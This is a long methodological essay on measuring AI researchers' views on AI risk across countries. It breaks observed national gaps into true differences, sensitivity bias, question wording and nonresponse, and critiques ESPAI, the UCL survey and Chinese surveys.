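# How to Measure AI Researchers' Views on AI Risk Reliably Across Countries and Political Systems

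## What surveys of AI researchers measure and why country comparisons can mislead

Surveys of AI researchers ask people who study and build artificial intelligence (AI) how fast they think it will advance, what good it will do, and how likely it is to end in catastrophe. Governments, campaigners and journalists treat the answers as a measure of expert opinion. Many also want to know whether researchers in China, the United States and Europe see the same dangers. Comparing countries is much harder to get right, because a survey can show a clear difference between two countries even when their researchers hold identical views.

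There is no register of AI researchers, so each survey team decides for itself who counts as one. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts runs. That round invited people who had published in 2022 at five leading conferences or in one leading journal. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed preprint authors in four branches of computer science, including engineers who only apply AI and social scientists who study it. About 77% of the respondents worked at universities or research organisations. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an appeal to the US government, has signatures from 1,171 employees of frontier companies, the firms that build the most capable systems. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial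 Intelligence* (2026) draws on 272 specialists in AI risk, only nine of whom worked at such a company.

People who cite AI researchers' views disagree about why they matter. Grace and colleagues value researchers as forecasters who can make educated guesses because they know the technology and have watched it develop, though they are "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting". In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the University College London team behind the O'Donovan survey disclaims any predictive power and values the answers as a record of how the people steering the technology perceive its risks. The two groups also disagree about whether to ask for probabilities. Both need answers that match what respondents believe, so a researcher who shades an answer to please an employer makes the data less reliable for either purpose.

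Researchers' views on AI risk quickly reach politics and the press. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, supports its claim of a "broad consensus" partly with the ESPAI finding that 38% of respondents, a minority, saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. McGreevy (2026) based a headline on one person's estimate, *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*. Two months later, Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

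### Three kinds of risk attitude

Those examples mix different things. "Risk attitude" here means a researcher's views on AI's dangers, though economists use the term for willingness to take risks. It covers an estimate of the probability of catastrophe, a rating of concern and a policy preference, and ESPAI asked for all three.

Grace and colleagues asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. The median answer was 5% and the mean 16%, because a minority gave very high figures. They also asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved. About 86% of respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information, and 73% did so for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. Grace and colleagues note that a high rating is ambiguous, since a respondent may find a scenario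 especially likely or especially disastrous. On policy, they asked which pace of progress over the next five years would leave respondents most optimistic for humanity. About 35% chose a slower pace, 38% chose a faster one, and the rest chose the current speed.

Researchers' answers about one kind of attitude to AI are a poor guide to their answers about another. In ESPAI, 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, yet slightly more favoured speeding up AI progress than slowing it down. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked respondents for the one thing that most worried them about AI, only 3% named existential risk. The same researcher could put the chance of extinction at 10%, name misinformation as the biggest worry, and want faster progress. If a team compares Chinese answers about concern with American answers about probability, the difference may therefore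 come from the questions as well as the countries.

### Chance error and bias

Most country comparisons are of prevalence, the share of a group that holds a given view. If 400 of a country's 1,000 AI researchers think governments should slow AI down, the prevalence is 40%. A survey team rarely reaches all 1,000, so it estimates the prevalence from those who answer, and the estimate can be wrong in two ways.

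Chance error is the luck of the draw. Another random sample would contain slightly different people and give a slightly different figure, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. The standard error is the typical size of that error. For a prevalence *p* and a simple random sample of *n* people, it is

standard error = √( *p* × (1 − *p*) / *n* )

If 40% of researchers hold a view and a survey samples 400 of them, the standard error of the estimated percentage is about 2.4 percentage points. Halving it takes four times as many respondents, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. The same is true of averages, whose standard error is the standard deviation of the answers divided by √*n*. ESPAI's extinction question was answered by 149 people in 2022 and 1,321 in 2023, and the standard error of the average answer fell from about 1.8 points to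 0.6.

Bias shifts an estimate in the same direction every time, so a larger sample does not correct for a question that people misread or are afraid to answer. Another random group in the 2023 ESPAI got a slightly different extinction question, about humans failing to control advanced AI. Its median answer was 10%, double that of the general question. On a natural reading, extinction through loss of control is one way for AI advances to cause extinction, so it can hardly be more probable than extinction from AI advances in general. Because the groups were assigned at random, the higher median came from the wording.

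### The four parts of an observed gap

We can see where bias enters a country comparison by tracing one country's figure from *T*, the true prevalence of a view among all its AI researchers, to the published result.

Only some of the researchers invited to a survey reply, and the view being measured may be more or less common among them than among everyone invited. Call that difference *W*, for who replied. Some respondents, perhaps reading the question in translation, take it to mean something the team did not intend. Call the resulting shift in answers *Q*. Some respondents understand the question but give an answer they do not believe because the question is sensitive. The resulting gap between what people report and what they believe is sensitivity bias, *S*. It includes social desirability bias, which comes from wanting to look good, and bias from fear of punishment. Sensitivity bias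 arises when respondents think that somebody who matters to them could learn their answer, prefers a particular one, and could make them face consequences for giving another.

The observed share in each country is the sum *T* + *S* + *Q* + *W*, give or take chance error. Subtract country B from country A and the observed gap falls into four parts:

observed gap = (*T*ᴀ − *T*ʙ) + (*S*ᴀ − *S*ʙ) + (*Q*ᴀ − *Q*ʙ) + (*W*ᴀ − *W*ʙ)

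The measured gap between two countries is the true gap plus the differences in sensitivity bias, in how people understand the question, and in who replied. The sum holds by construction because each term is the step from one stage to the next. A single cause can affect more than one term. Fear, for example, adds to sensitivity bias when a researcher gives a false answer, and to the difference in who replied when a researcher deletes the invitation.

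Suppose 40% of researchers in each of two countries believe governments should slow the development of the most capable AI systems, and a team surveys them on this question. In country A, worried researchers are slightly more willing to reply, a few respondents read "slow" loosely as "regulate", and a few hide their view from their employers. In country B, the translation of "slow" sounds more like "halt", which puts off some supporters of a slowdown. The government there has also denounced the idea, and supporters making up another 7 percentage points of respondents say no.

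| Percentage points | Country A | Country B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True prevalence | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Who replied | +3 | +1 | +2 |
| Understanding of the question | +1 | −2 | +3 |
| Sensitivity bias | −2 | −7 | +5 |
| Observed share | 42 | 32 | 10 |

The survey shows a 10-point gap between two groups with identical views, and the usual significance test would not reveal the error. With 400 respondents in each country, the standard error of the gap is about 3.4 points. Chance alone would produce a gap this wide about three times in a thousand, so most analysts would call the difference real. Surveying 4,000 respondents in each country would reduce the standard error to about 1.1 points but leave the gap at 10, making analysts more confident in the wrong conclusion.

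Bias distorts the comparison only when it differs between the countries. If researchers in country A also under-reported by 7 points, the sensitivity terms would cancel and the gap would shrink to 5 points, although both published shares would be too low. A team that wants to estimate the level in one country therefore has to remove the bias even if it is the same in both.

Concealment leaves the gap between two countries unchanged only if it lowers both figures by the same number of percentage points. Suppose instead that a quarter of the people who hold a view hide it in both countries, and that the true shares are 60% and 40%. The survey would find 45% and 30%, a gap of 15 points instead of 20. Equal rates of concealment shrink a real gap but cannot create or reverse one. If the rates differ, the survey can show a gap that doesn't exist, reverse a real one, or hide it. For example, suppose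 40% of researchers in country A and 50% in country B favoured a slowdown. If a fifth of those supporters in B hid their view and nobody in A did, the survey would find 40% support in both countries.

Evidence on how large the question-understanding term gets in practice is easy to find. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compared five national polls from the same year, each of which worded the question differently. The share of American adults who said AI was moving too fast or should slow down ranged from 55% to 77%. Differences in timing and sampling may explain some of that 22-point spread, but it is more than twice the gap in the example above, and it arose without any translation between languages.

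It is hard to judge whether the researchers who reply to a survey are representative, because the views of those who don't reply are unknown. ESPAI had a response rate of 15%, and O'Donovan and colleagues 7.6%. If 15% of invited researchers reply and 40% of them hold a view, the share among everyone invited could in principle be anywhere from 6% to 91%. Grace and colleagues looked for signs of a skew and found none large enough to matter much. Even the likely direction of a skew is unclear. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field, but a survey known to be about danger could just as well attract worried researchers.

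A direct question, one whose answer reveals the respondent's position, gives the team one number per country. No calculation can separate that number into respondents' actual views and the effects of sensitivity bias, differences in understanding, and differences in who replied. Survey researchers therefore use a different method for each problem. Indirect questions address sensitivity bias by hiding each person's answer while still letting the team estimate the share of the group that holds a view. Careful translation and fixed test cases address differences in understanding, and comparable lists of invitees address differences in who replied.

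### Pressure in democracies, companies and authoritarian states

Sensitivity bias can affect surveys in open societies as well as in authoritarian states. The social referent, meaning the person or body a respondent has in mind when deciding how to answer, may be an employer, a grant committee or colleagues as well as a government.

In 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*. The drafters kept it to one sentence because, according to its preamble, it "can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks. They were writing mainly about people in democracies. The difficulty persisted inside companies. According to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote that many executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press while voicing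 fear in private. This is one account from someone who left in protest, and it concerns press statements, not anonymous questionnaires. It is consistent with O'Donovan and colleagues' worry that company interests encourage secrecy and will make researchers' voices harder to hear.

Politicians in democracies apply pressure too. Hendrix reports that in September 2026 President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown and complained of "negative forces" raising the subject. An American researcher on a federal grant or a temporary visa might reasonably hesitate to tick "much slower". Pressure can also lead researchers to overstate their concern. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and a junior colleague who privately thinks the danger is exaggerated may prefer to sound worried.

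In an authoritarian state, respondents more often worry about how the government will judge their answers, and the penalty for a wrong answer may be far heavier. The effect still depends on the question. In September 2026 TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reported that China had called the proposal a "Cold War tactic". For a researcher in Beijing, a question about slowing AI down is now close to a question about whether the Americans are right. A question about job losses may not be sensitive in this way, and one about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations could be much more sensitive. The same Chinese respondents could thus be candid on some questions and guarded on others, so a team has to estimate sensitivity bias for each question as well as each country.

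## Existing surveys of AI researchers and what their country comparisons got wrong

Comparisons of AI researchers' views across countries rely on a handful of surveys, most of which had another purpose. ESPAI collects forecasts, and the University College London (UCL) survey compared researchers with the British public. The surveys run in China questioned only people there, so anyone who wanted a comparison had to get data on other countries from other sources. Before trusting a difference between countries based on any of these surveys, a reader needs to know whom the team invited, in what language, when, and how many replied.

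### How ESPAI found its respondents

The 2023 round of ESPAI is the best documented of these surveys. Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 authors' names from six publication venues and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. After 1,607 messages bounced, 18,459 people remained, and 2,778 of them answered at least one question between 11 and 24 October 2023, a response rate of 15%. The team emailed each person a private link and promised to anonymise the results, so respondents had to trust the team to do so. Grace and colleagues don't mention a non-English version.

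The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, so that worried researchers would have no special reason to take part. The team first offered $50 to a random 5% of its list and nothing to another 5%. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, and the team then offered $50 to everyone. In some countries, though, the payment service could not pay respondents, who could only direct the money to a charity. Most people find that less motivating than cash, and those who reply for it may care more about the subject. The payment may therefore reduce bias in the pooled results but make the kinds of people who replied differ more between countries.

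To check for skew, Grace and colleagues took random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents and looked up their region, gender, citations, PhD start year and sector in public sources. People in Asia were 84% as likely to reply as the average invitee, and authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. Women were markedly less likely to reply than men. The figure for industry researchers was 61%, but it was defined differently in two versions of the paper. In the January 2024 preprint, it was industry researchers' response rate relative to the average. In the October 2025 journal version, it was industry's share of respondents relative to its share of non-respondents, which at a 15% response rate works out to about 65% of the average response rate. Under either definition, the survey under-represents industry researchers by more than a third, and they have the most to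 fear from an employer.

The 84% for Asia is uncertain. If 38% of the sampled respondents and 45% of the sampled non-respondents were in Asia, which gives roughly that ratio, the seven-point difference would be only about twice its standard error. The true shortfall could be negligible or almost twice as large as the estimate. The figure also pools a whole continent, so the Chinese response rate could be far below the Indian one. And the check covers only traits that a web search can reveal, such as citations and PhD dates. If worried researchers in Beijing deleted the invitation more often than unworried ones, the Chinese figures for concern would be too low and the check would not detect it.

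### What "Asia" meant

ESPAI's regional results group respondents by where they earned their undergraduate degree. In the analysis of when AI will match humans, 624 had studied in Asia, 499 in Europe, 414 in North America and 72 elsewhere.

The Asian group merges China, India, Japan and every other Asian country, whose governments differ greatly in what they tolerate, so its average may not describe any of them. Suppose China-educated researchers make up 60% of the group and 30% of them favour a slowdown, against 55% of the rest. The Asian figure is then 40%, which is 10 points too high for the China-educated researchers and 15 points too low for the rest.

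Grouping researchers by where they studied also ignores where they live now. A researcher with a bachelor's degree from Tsinghua University in Beijing who has spent ten years at a company in California counts as Asian, and so does a classmate who never left Beijing. The first may worry about a manager or a visa officer, and the second about a university party committee. Someone who studied in Michigan and now runs a laboratory in Shanghai counts as North American. Place of study is a sensible variable for asking whether education affects people's views, but it cannot show what researchers in China think.

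The two uses of "Asia" have already been confused. In the paper, the 84% response figure is for "people in Asia", a group the team guessed from public data. In October 2025, Katja Grace applied the same figure to people who did their undergraduate study in Asia, in an AI Impacts *FAQ* replying to critics of the method. If the paper is right, the response figure and the opinion figures describe two different groups, both labelled "Asia".

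### Three regional results that do not agree

The most consistent regional finding is that Asia-educated respondents expected high-level machine intelligence sooner than North America-educated respondents did, in 2016, 2022 and 2023. ESPAI defines high-level machine intelligence as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023, Asia-educated respondents expected it 11 years earlier than all other respondents combined.

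The answers about danger are much less consistent. Besides the extinction question, Grace and colleagues asked all respondents to assume high-level machine intelligence will exist and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes. The median answers were as follows.

| Median probability | Studied in Asia | Studied in North America |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction or similar disempowerment | 10% | 5% |
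| Extremely good outcome | 15% | 10% |
| On balance good | 30% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 15% |
| Extremely bad outcome (e.g. human extinction) | 5% | 5% |

The median answer to the extinction question among Europe-educated researchers was also 5%. Depending on which rows they read, a journalist could report that Asian researchers are twice as worried as Western ones (the first row), no different from them (the last row), or more hopeful (the rows on good and bad outcomes).

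Some of this may be consistent after all. The question about five outcomes is conditional on the advanced machines existing, but the extinction question is not. People who are more confident that such machines are coming could therefore give a higher figure for extinction without being more pessimistic about what happens once the machines arrive. Wording also affects answers, as ESPAI's experiments with different versions of a question have shown.

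The doubled median may also reflect only a small difference in answers. Respondents favour round numbers and tend to pick 5% or 10% rather than a number in between, so a small shift can double the median. On the general extinction question, 47% of all respondents answered 10% or higher. On the version about losing control of AI, 51% did, and that four-point difference moved the median from 5% to 10%. The regional medians could differ for the same reason. With 624 people in one group and 414 in the other, the standard error of a difference between two shares near 50% is about 3.2 points, so chance alone could produce a four-point gap. The regional gap could also be much larger, since medians alone do not show its size. Grace and colleagues report no significance test for it, but their anonymised answers are public, so anyone could settle the question by comparing the share who answered 10%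 or higher in each region.

### Does agreement across regions make the result robust?

Grace and colleagues write that the similarity of answers across question versions, survey rounds, sectors and regions "appears to be robust evidence" that most AI researchers saw a nontrivial risk of extinction or a similar catastrophe. The similarity across regions does little to support this claim about the overall level of concern.

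Comparing groups can reveal only errors that differ between them. Everyone got the same invitation from the same team and, as far as the paper shows, the same English questions. If an opening block about superhuman machines raised everyone's estimate slightly, the medians for Asia, Europe and North America would still agree, but all three would be too high. Equal medians could also hide a real difference if respondents educated in Asia were more worried but some of those working in China understated their concern. The answers were also not especially similar, since one of the two regional comparisons shows a ratio of two to one.

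The claim that most researchers see such a risk depends much more on who replied. About 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Since 15% of those invited responded, a majority of everyone invited holds that view only if at least 49% of non-respondents do, which is about nine points below the share among respondents. A weaker claim, that about a third of those invited hold the view, is much safer, because it would be true even if only 30% of non-respondents held it.

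AI Impacts argues that a skew of that kind is unlikely. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. Unworried researchers therefore did not quit in large numbers when they reached the questions about extinction. AI Impacts also calculated that even if the 5% who dropped out were the least worried respondents, and another 5% of the least worried skipped the extinction question, the median answer to that question would still be 5%. In 2022 the team varied the logos and affiliations in the invitation, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its alarm about AI, and saw no consistent effect on response rates.

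The reply's best evidence is that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had a median extinction estimate of 5%, the same as the whole sample. These people are unlikely to have joined the survey to raise an alarm. The reply is convincing on the 5% median but less convincing on how much opinion varies with interest. AI Impacts says that people who had thought a lot gave "similar and somewhat higher" numbers. In one table of the journal paper, 71% of that group put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. Another table gives a median of 5% on the same question for people who had thought more. Both tables cannot be right, because if 71% of the group answered above 10%, the median must also be above 10%.

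The most relevant reply to critics for country comparisons is AI Impacts' argument about Asia. It reasons that Asia-educated researchers responded less often and gave higher risk estimates, so a fully representative survey would find more concern, contrary to what the critics suggest. That holds for the pooled result, but the correction is small. Taking the 84% at face value, the Asia-educated would be about 46% of the invited researchers, compared with 39% of the respondents. Weighting answers to correct that mix also assumes that researchers who responded think like those from the same region who did not, and that assumption is in doubt.

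The mix of professions matters in the same way. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). On whether people overstate catastrophic risks from AI, safety researchers averaged 1.57, while academics and engineers each averaged above 3.2. If safety researchers made up a tenth of one country's respondents and none of another's, the national averages would differ by nearly 0.2 points even if the academics and engineers in both countries agreed. That difference is modest, and AI Impacts estimates that safety researchers made up at most about 10% of its sample. Smaller surveys that recruit through personal networks could be skewed much more.

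### Asking researchers about China

For an earlier survey in 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues invited 2,652 people who had published in 2018 at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 (20%) took part. Among other things, Zhang's team asked how much respondents trusted various organisations to shape AI in the public interest. Respondents had little trust in the Chinese military, Chinese technology firms, the American military or Facebook.

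These results show what an international sample of conference authors thought about Chinese institutions. They provide very little evidence of what researchers in China believe, though they are easy to misread as a gap between countries. The question is also far more sensitive for some respondents than for others. A professor in Ohio risks nothing by marking the Chinese military as untrustworthy. A doctoral student in Ohio with parents in Wuhan might hesitate, and a professor in Wuhan would have strong reasons to give a respectful answer or skip the question.

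Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey also asked for probabilities of the five long-run outcomes, in the format ESPAI uses. Grace and colleagues report that its median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 2%. ESPAI surveyed authors from the same two conferences in 2016 and 2022 and found a median of 5% both times. Differences in who replied, earlier questions in the survey, and a tendency to give round numbers are likelier causes than researchers becoming more optimistic in 2019 and then more pessimistic again. Since surveys of nearly the same population can differ this much, a difference between 5% in one region and 10% in another is weak evidence about geography.

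### The UCL survey and its response rate

The UCL team invited far more people, and a smaller share answered. O'Donovan and colleagues listed 165,226 people who had written 43,325 papers posted to a preprint server between January 2020 and February 2024, picked 99,516 at random, and emailed them. The survey was open from 20 June to 22 July 2024, in English only, with no payment. Everyone on the list had published in English, so most could presumably read the questions, but judging how strong a word like "worry" is in a second language is a different skill from reading a technical paper.

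The UCL survey's 7.6% response rate counts everyone who started the questionnaire, including more than 2,000 people who did not finish it. UCL cites RR6, a standard formula that counts partial interviews as responses and gives the highest rate of its family. But a questionnaire that someone opened and abandoned is hardly a partial interview. AI Impacts, defending ESPAI, compares a 4% rate for the UCL survey, which counts only the answers UCL analysed, with ESPAI's 15%, which includes everyone who answered at least one question. Neither side compares like with like, but the published counts allow a fairer comparison.

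| | ESPAI 2023 | UCL 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 18,459 | 99,516 |
| Opened or started | 3,270 (17.7%) | 7,595 (7.6%) |
| Finished | 2,650 (14.4%) | 5,318 (5.3%) |
| Included in the analysis | 2,778 (15.0%) | 4,260 (4.3%) |

The ESPAI total leaves out messages that bounced, and O'Donovan and colleagues do not mention removing any, so the UCL percentages may be slightly too low. On the fair comparison, ESPAI's response rate was still more than twice as high. The last row of the UCL column is smaller than the one above it because the team dropped a fifth of the completed questionnaires, those where the respondent had not clicked "yes" on the consent form. Nobody knows whether the share of people who answer every question but don't tick the consent box differs by country, but respondents nervous about leaving a record might do this.

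AI Impacts has a weaker case when it calls the survey's population "not transparent". The March 2026 paper gives the four subject categories, the dates and the counts, so another team could rebuild the list.

The UCL data record the country where respondents now work, which a country comparison needs and ESPAI's published regional results lack. Of the 3,765 respondents who gave a country, 25% worked in the United States, 11% in the United Kingdom and 8% in China, while 29% lived in European Union countries. The Chinese group is about 300 people, so the standard error for a view held by half of them would be just under 3 percentage points, small enough to detect a large difference from the Americans. O'Donovan and colleagues did not publish a country comparison. They tested whether the worries respondents named differed by gender, sector, optimism and two opinions, but not by country.

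They instead published a comparison between researchers worldwide and the British public. Some 87% of the researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, against 57% of the public in a 2023 poll by the UK's Office for National Statistics. Among the researchers, 9% thought the risks were greater, against 28% of the public. This comparison mixes differences in occupation with differences in geography. The team warns against reading it too precisely and reports that its UK-based researchers did not differ substantially from the rest on any major issue. That check is sensible but rests on only about 400 people. Hidden opinions in China could not explain the result either. Even if every respondent there secretly believed that the risks were greater, the worldwide share would rise from 9% to at most 17%, still below the public's 28%.

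So the gap between researchers and the public is probably real. But using the 87% as a figure for "Western researchers" would be a mistake, and comparing it with a poll of another country's public would be worse.

### What one question about benefits and risks leaves out

Bao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,352 AI scientists, in a study that O'Donovan and colleagues describe briefly. Bao's team took names from the Web of Science, a database of journal articles, and invited only each paper's corresponding author, who handles correspondence about it. About 8% replied. Conventions for choosing the corresponding author differ between fields and countries. Where it is usually the head of the laboratory, the sample will be older and more senior than where it is usually the student who did the work. Comparing two such countries would partly mean comparing professors with students.

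The team used latent profile analysis, a statistical method that groups respondents by their pattern of answers. The results show why a single question on the balance of benefits and risks is a poor basis for comparing countries. The largest group of scientists, 40.9%, was ambivalent, seeing both high benefits and high risks, compared with 21.2% of the public. Another 20.6% of the scientists were plainly positive, compared with 4.4% of the public, and 9.5% were sceptical, compared with 25.3%.

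In two countries, 87% of researchers could say that the benefits outweigh or match the risks, but most of that group could be enthusiasts who see hardly any danger in one country and ambivalent people who expect both enormous benefits and grave harm in the other. Their governments would face quite different pressure from their scientists. However, Bao and colleagues compared scientists with the public, and the types of attitude found in a mixed sample may not hold within each country. That depends on whether the questions work the same way everywhere, which invariance tests are meant to check.

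### Surveys run inside China

*Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Yi Zeng and Kang Sun of the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence in Beijing, is often cited in arguments about Chinese attitudes. It asked people in China whether strong AI can be developed and whether it should be. "Strong AI" usually means machines with general, human-like intelligence, and some writers add consciousness to the definition. ESPAI defines high-level machine intelligence by whether machines can do tasks better and more cheaply than people. Someone could reasonably expect one and not the other, so the two surveys' dates and probabilities are not directly comparable. Zeng has also advised the Chinese government on AI, and developing the technology is national policy. Respondents who knew of his role may have had an official audience in mind when they answered whether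 the country should develop it.

The other is a student survey from April 2024. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University, China's two most prestigious universities. Eighty percent agreed that AI will do more good than harm for society, and 7.5% took the opposite view. Corvino and Li compared these answers with foreign polls and concluded that the students were less concerned about AI than people in the United States and Europe. They had translated many of their questions from Western surveys to allow this comparison, which is more care than most comparisons of this kind take.

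The samples still don't match, because the foreign polls covered the general public and the Chinese survey covered students in their late teens and twenties at two elite universities. In the UCL figures, researchers and the British public were 30 points apart on the balance of benefits and risks, which shows how much the choice of sample matters. Students are not researchers, but they are much closer to the field and its rewards than a random adult.

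In a 2022 Ipsos poll, however, 78% of Chinese respondents saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI, almost the same as the students' figure, compared with 35% of Americans. A real national difference in public mood seems likely, but its size is less certain. Ipsos's online panel in China is more urban and educated than the country, and some of the gap may come from response style, such as a habit of agreeing with whatever statement one is given. The poll is also not evidence about AI researchers. Judging by the UCL and Bao surveys, American researchers are far more positive than the American public, so the gap between Chinese and American researchers could be much smaller.

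Corvino and Li also collected students' WeChat IDs in order to pay them. WeChat is China's dominant messaging and payment app, and users have to verify their identity to receive money through it. The team therefore held an identifier that could be traced to a real person, and students know that the app's owner cooperates with the authorities. Few students would feel endangered by a question on whether AI does more good than harm, but agreeing was also the comfortable answer because the Chinese government promotes AI as an engine of growth. Collecting IDs could distort answers far more on questions about state surveillance or a government-imposed pause. Payment helps reduce nonresponse bias, but collecting the IDs needed to make it can worsen sensitivity bias.

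As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published survey from 2025 or 2026 of AI researchers working in China, though a survey in Chinese with little circulation abroad would be easy to miss. AI Impacts ran another round of ESPAI in 2024 and in October 2025 still said the results were forthcoming. Comparing old Chinese data with new Western data is unreliable because opinion may be changing quickly. Support for a slowdown was 35% in ESPAI's 2023 round and above half in the survey Sandle reported in November 2026. The two questions differ, but a comparison of the 2024 students with the 2026 researchers would still mix the effects of nationality with those of two and a half years of news.

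The table below applies the four-part sum to each survey. A survey can recover the true difference between two countries only if it compares the groups that the claim is about, so the second column shows whether it does. The other three columns show what each team did about the three sources of bias.

| Survey | Groups compared | Sensitivity bias | Understanding of the question | Who replied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
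| ESPAI 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Regions of undergraduate study, with Asia pooled | Uncontrolled: direct questions and private links | Partly controlled: several wordings and trial interviews, but no check by country | Partly controlled: a check on visible traits, but payment varied by country |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Opinions about Chinese institutions, which are not opinions held in China | Uncontrolled, and severe for questions on militaries | Untested across countries | Partly controlled: the same two conferences for everyone, 20% response |
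| UCL 2024 (O'Donovan and colleagues) | Researchers worldwide and the UK public | Uncontrolled | Uncontrolled: English only | Uncontrolled: 5.3% finished, with no payment |
| Bao and colleagues, 2025 | Scientists and the public | Uncontrolled | Untested across countries | Uncontrolled: corresponding authors only, 8% response |
| Zeng and Sun, 2023 | China only, with no matching foreign sample | Uncontrolled | Uncontrolled: "strong AI" has several meanings | Uncontrolled |
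| Corvino and Li, 2024 | Elite Chinese students and foreign publics | Uncontrolled, and probably worsened by WeChat IDs | Partly controlled: translated questions, untested for equivalence | Uncontrolled: two universities |

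## Working out which questions are sensitive, and to whom

Existing surveys of AI researchers relied on direct questions. Indirect questions need many times more respondents for the same precision, and there are too few AI researchers to ask every question indirectly. A team therefore has to judge in advance which questions are likely to be sensitive, for whom, and in which direction the answers will be biased.

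### The four conditions for sensitivity bias

Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, give a theory for making that judgment. They argue that sensitivity bias affects a person's answer if and only if four conditions hold:

1. The respondent has a social referent in mind. This can be a government, a boss, an interviewer or the respondent's own self-image.
2. The respondent thinks the referent can work out the answer, exactly or roughly.
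3. The respondent thinks the referent prefers a particular answer, or prefers silence.
4. The respondent expects a cost for giving a different answer. The cost may be embarrassment, lost money, prison or harm to somebody else.

If one condition isn't met, a direct question may work well. For example, an American professor may know what the president thinks about AI and still answer honestly, because the White House is unlikely to see an anonymous questionnaire.

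The last three conditions concern what respondents believe, which may be mistaken. In *What We Know About Public Opinion in China*, Truex (2025) reports never having heard of a Chinese citizen getting into trouble over a survey answer. But someone who opens a survey link in China cannot tell who the researchers are or whether the government can see the answers, and that doubt satisfies the second condition. Truex also quotes the scholar Yasheng Huang, who has found that Chinese respondents sometimes treat a survey as an exam and try to guess the "standard" answer. These respondents may only be worried about getting it wrong, so a promise of confidentiality might not change their behaviour.

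The theory also helps with the size of the bias. Let *T* be the true prevalence of a view, *a* the share of its holders who deny it, and *b* the share of everyone else who falsely claim it. Then

sensitivity bias = (1 − *T*) × *b* − *T* × *a*

Suppose 60% of researchers trust their government to regulate AI, and a quarter of the other 40% say they do when they don't. The survey estimate will be 70%, which is 10 points too high. If only 10% of researchers hold a view, hiding it can lower the estimate by 10 points at most, while falsely claiming to hold it could raise the estimate by much more.

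Researchers' guesses about which topics are sensitive have a mixed record. Blair and colleagues gathered 264 list experiments, which ask respondents how many statements on a list apply to them and add the sensitive statement for a random half. The original researchers had expected bias in all 264. Where they expected under-reporting, it averaged only 4 points, and questions about racial prejudice showed no clear under-reporting. The expectations held up better where respondents might worry about how the state would react to their answers, with support for authoritarian regimes over-reported by 14 points on average. List experiments are imprecise, so Blair and colleagues could rule out average biases of 10 or 15 points on most topics but not smaller ones.

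### Six AI questions and four kinds of researcher

The table applies the four conditions to six views and four kinds of respondent, as of early December 2026. "Over-reported" means more people claim the view than hold it. The last column describes an employee of a large American AI company. Someone at a large Chinese company would face pressure from both their employer and the state.

| View | University, China | University, US | University, EU | Large AI company |
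|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI could well cause extinction | Unknown, probably small | Unknown: president hostile, many colleagues sympathetic | Probably little bias | Over-reported where leaders voice the fear, unknown elsewhere |
| I trust my government to regulate AI | Over-reported | Unknown | Unknown, probably small | Unknown |
| My country's armed forces should not use AI in weapons | Under-reported | Unknown | Unknown | Under-reported where the employer has defence contracts |
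| I worry about my government using AI for surveillance | Under-reported | Probably little bias | Probably little bias | Unknown |
| AI development should slow down | Under-reported if it sounds like the American proposal, otherwise unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Over-reported where leaders back it, unknown elsewhere |
| My employer is careless about AI safety | Under-reported, probably slightly | Probably little bias | Probably little bias | Under-reported, and often skipped |

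**Extinction.** This subject does not seem to be taboo for Chinese researchers, though many people would expect them to avoid it. In 2023 Yi Zeng, co-author of the survey on strong AI, told the United Nations Security Council that AI could cause human extinction, and the state-backed *Global Times* published the speech. This example comes from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute memo. Its statements were chosen to show China's willingness to cooperate, so they are not a balanced sample, but other sources agree with it. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes an expert commentary on the Chinese internet regulator's website that refers to loss-of-control risks threatening human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that in November 2026 *Qiushi*,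 the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could also threaten human survival.

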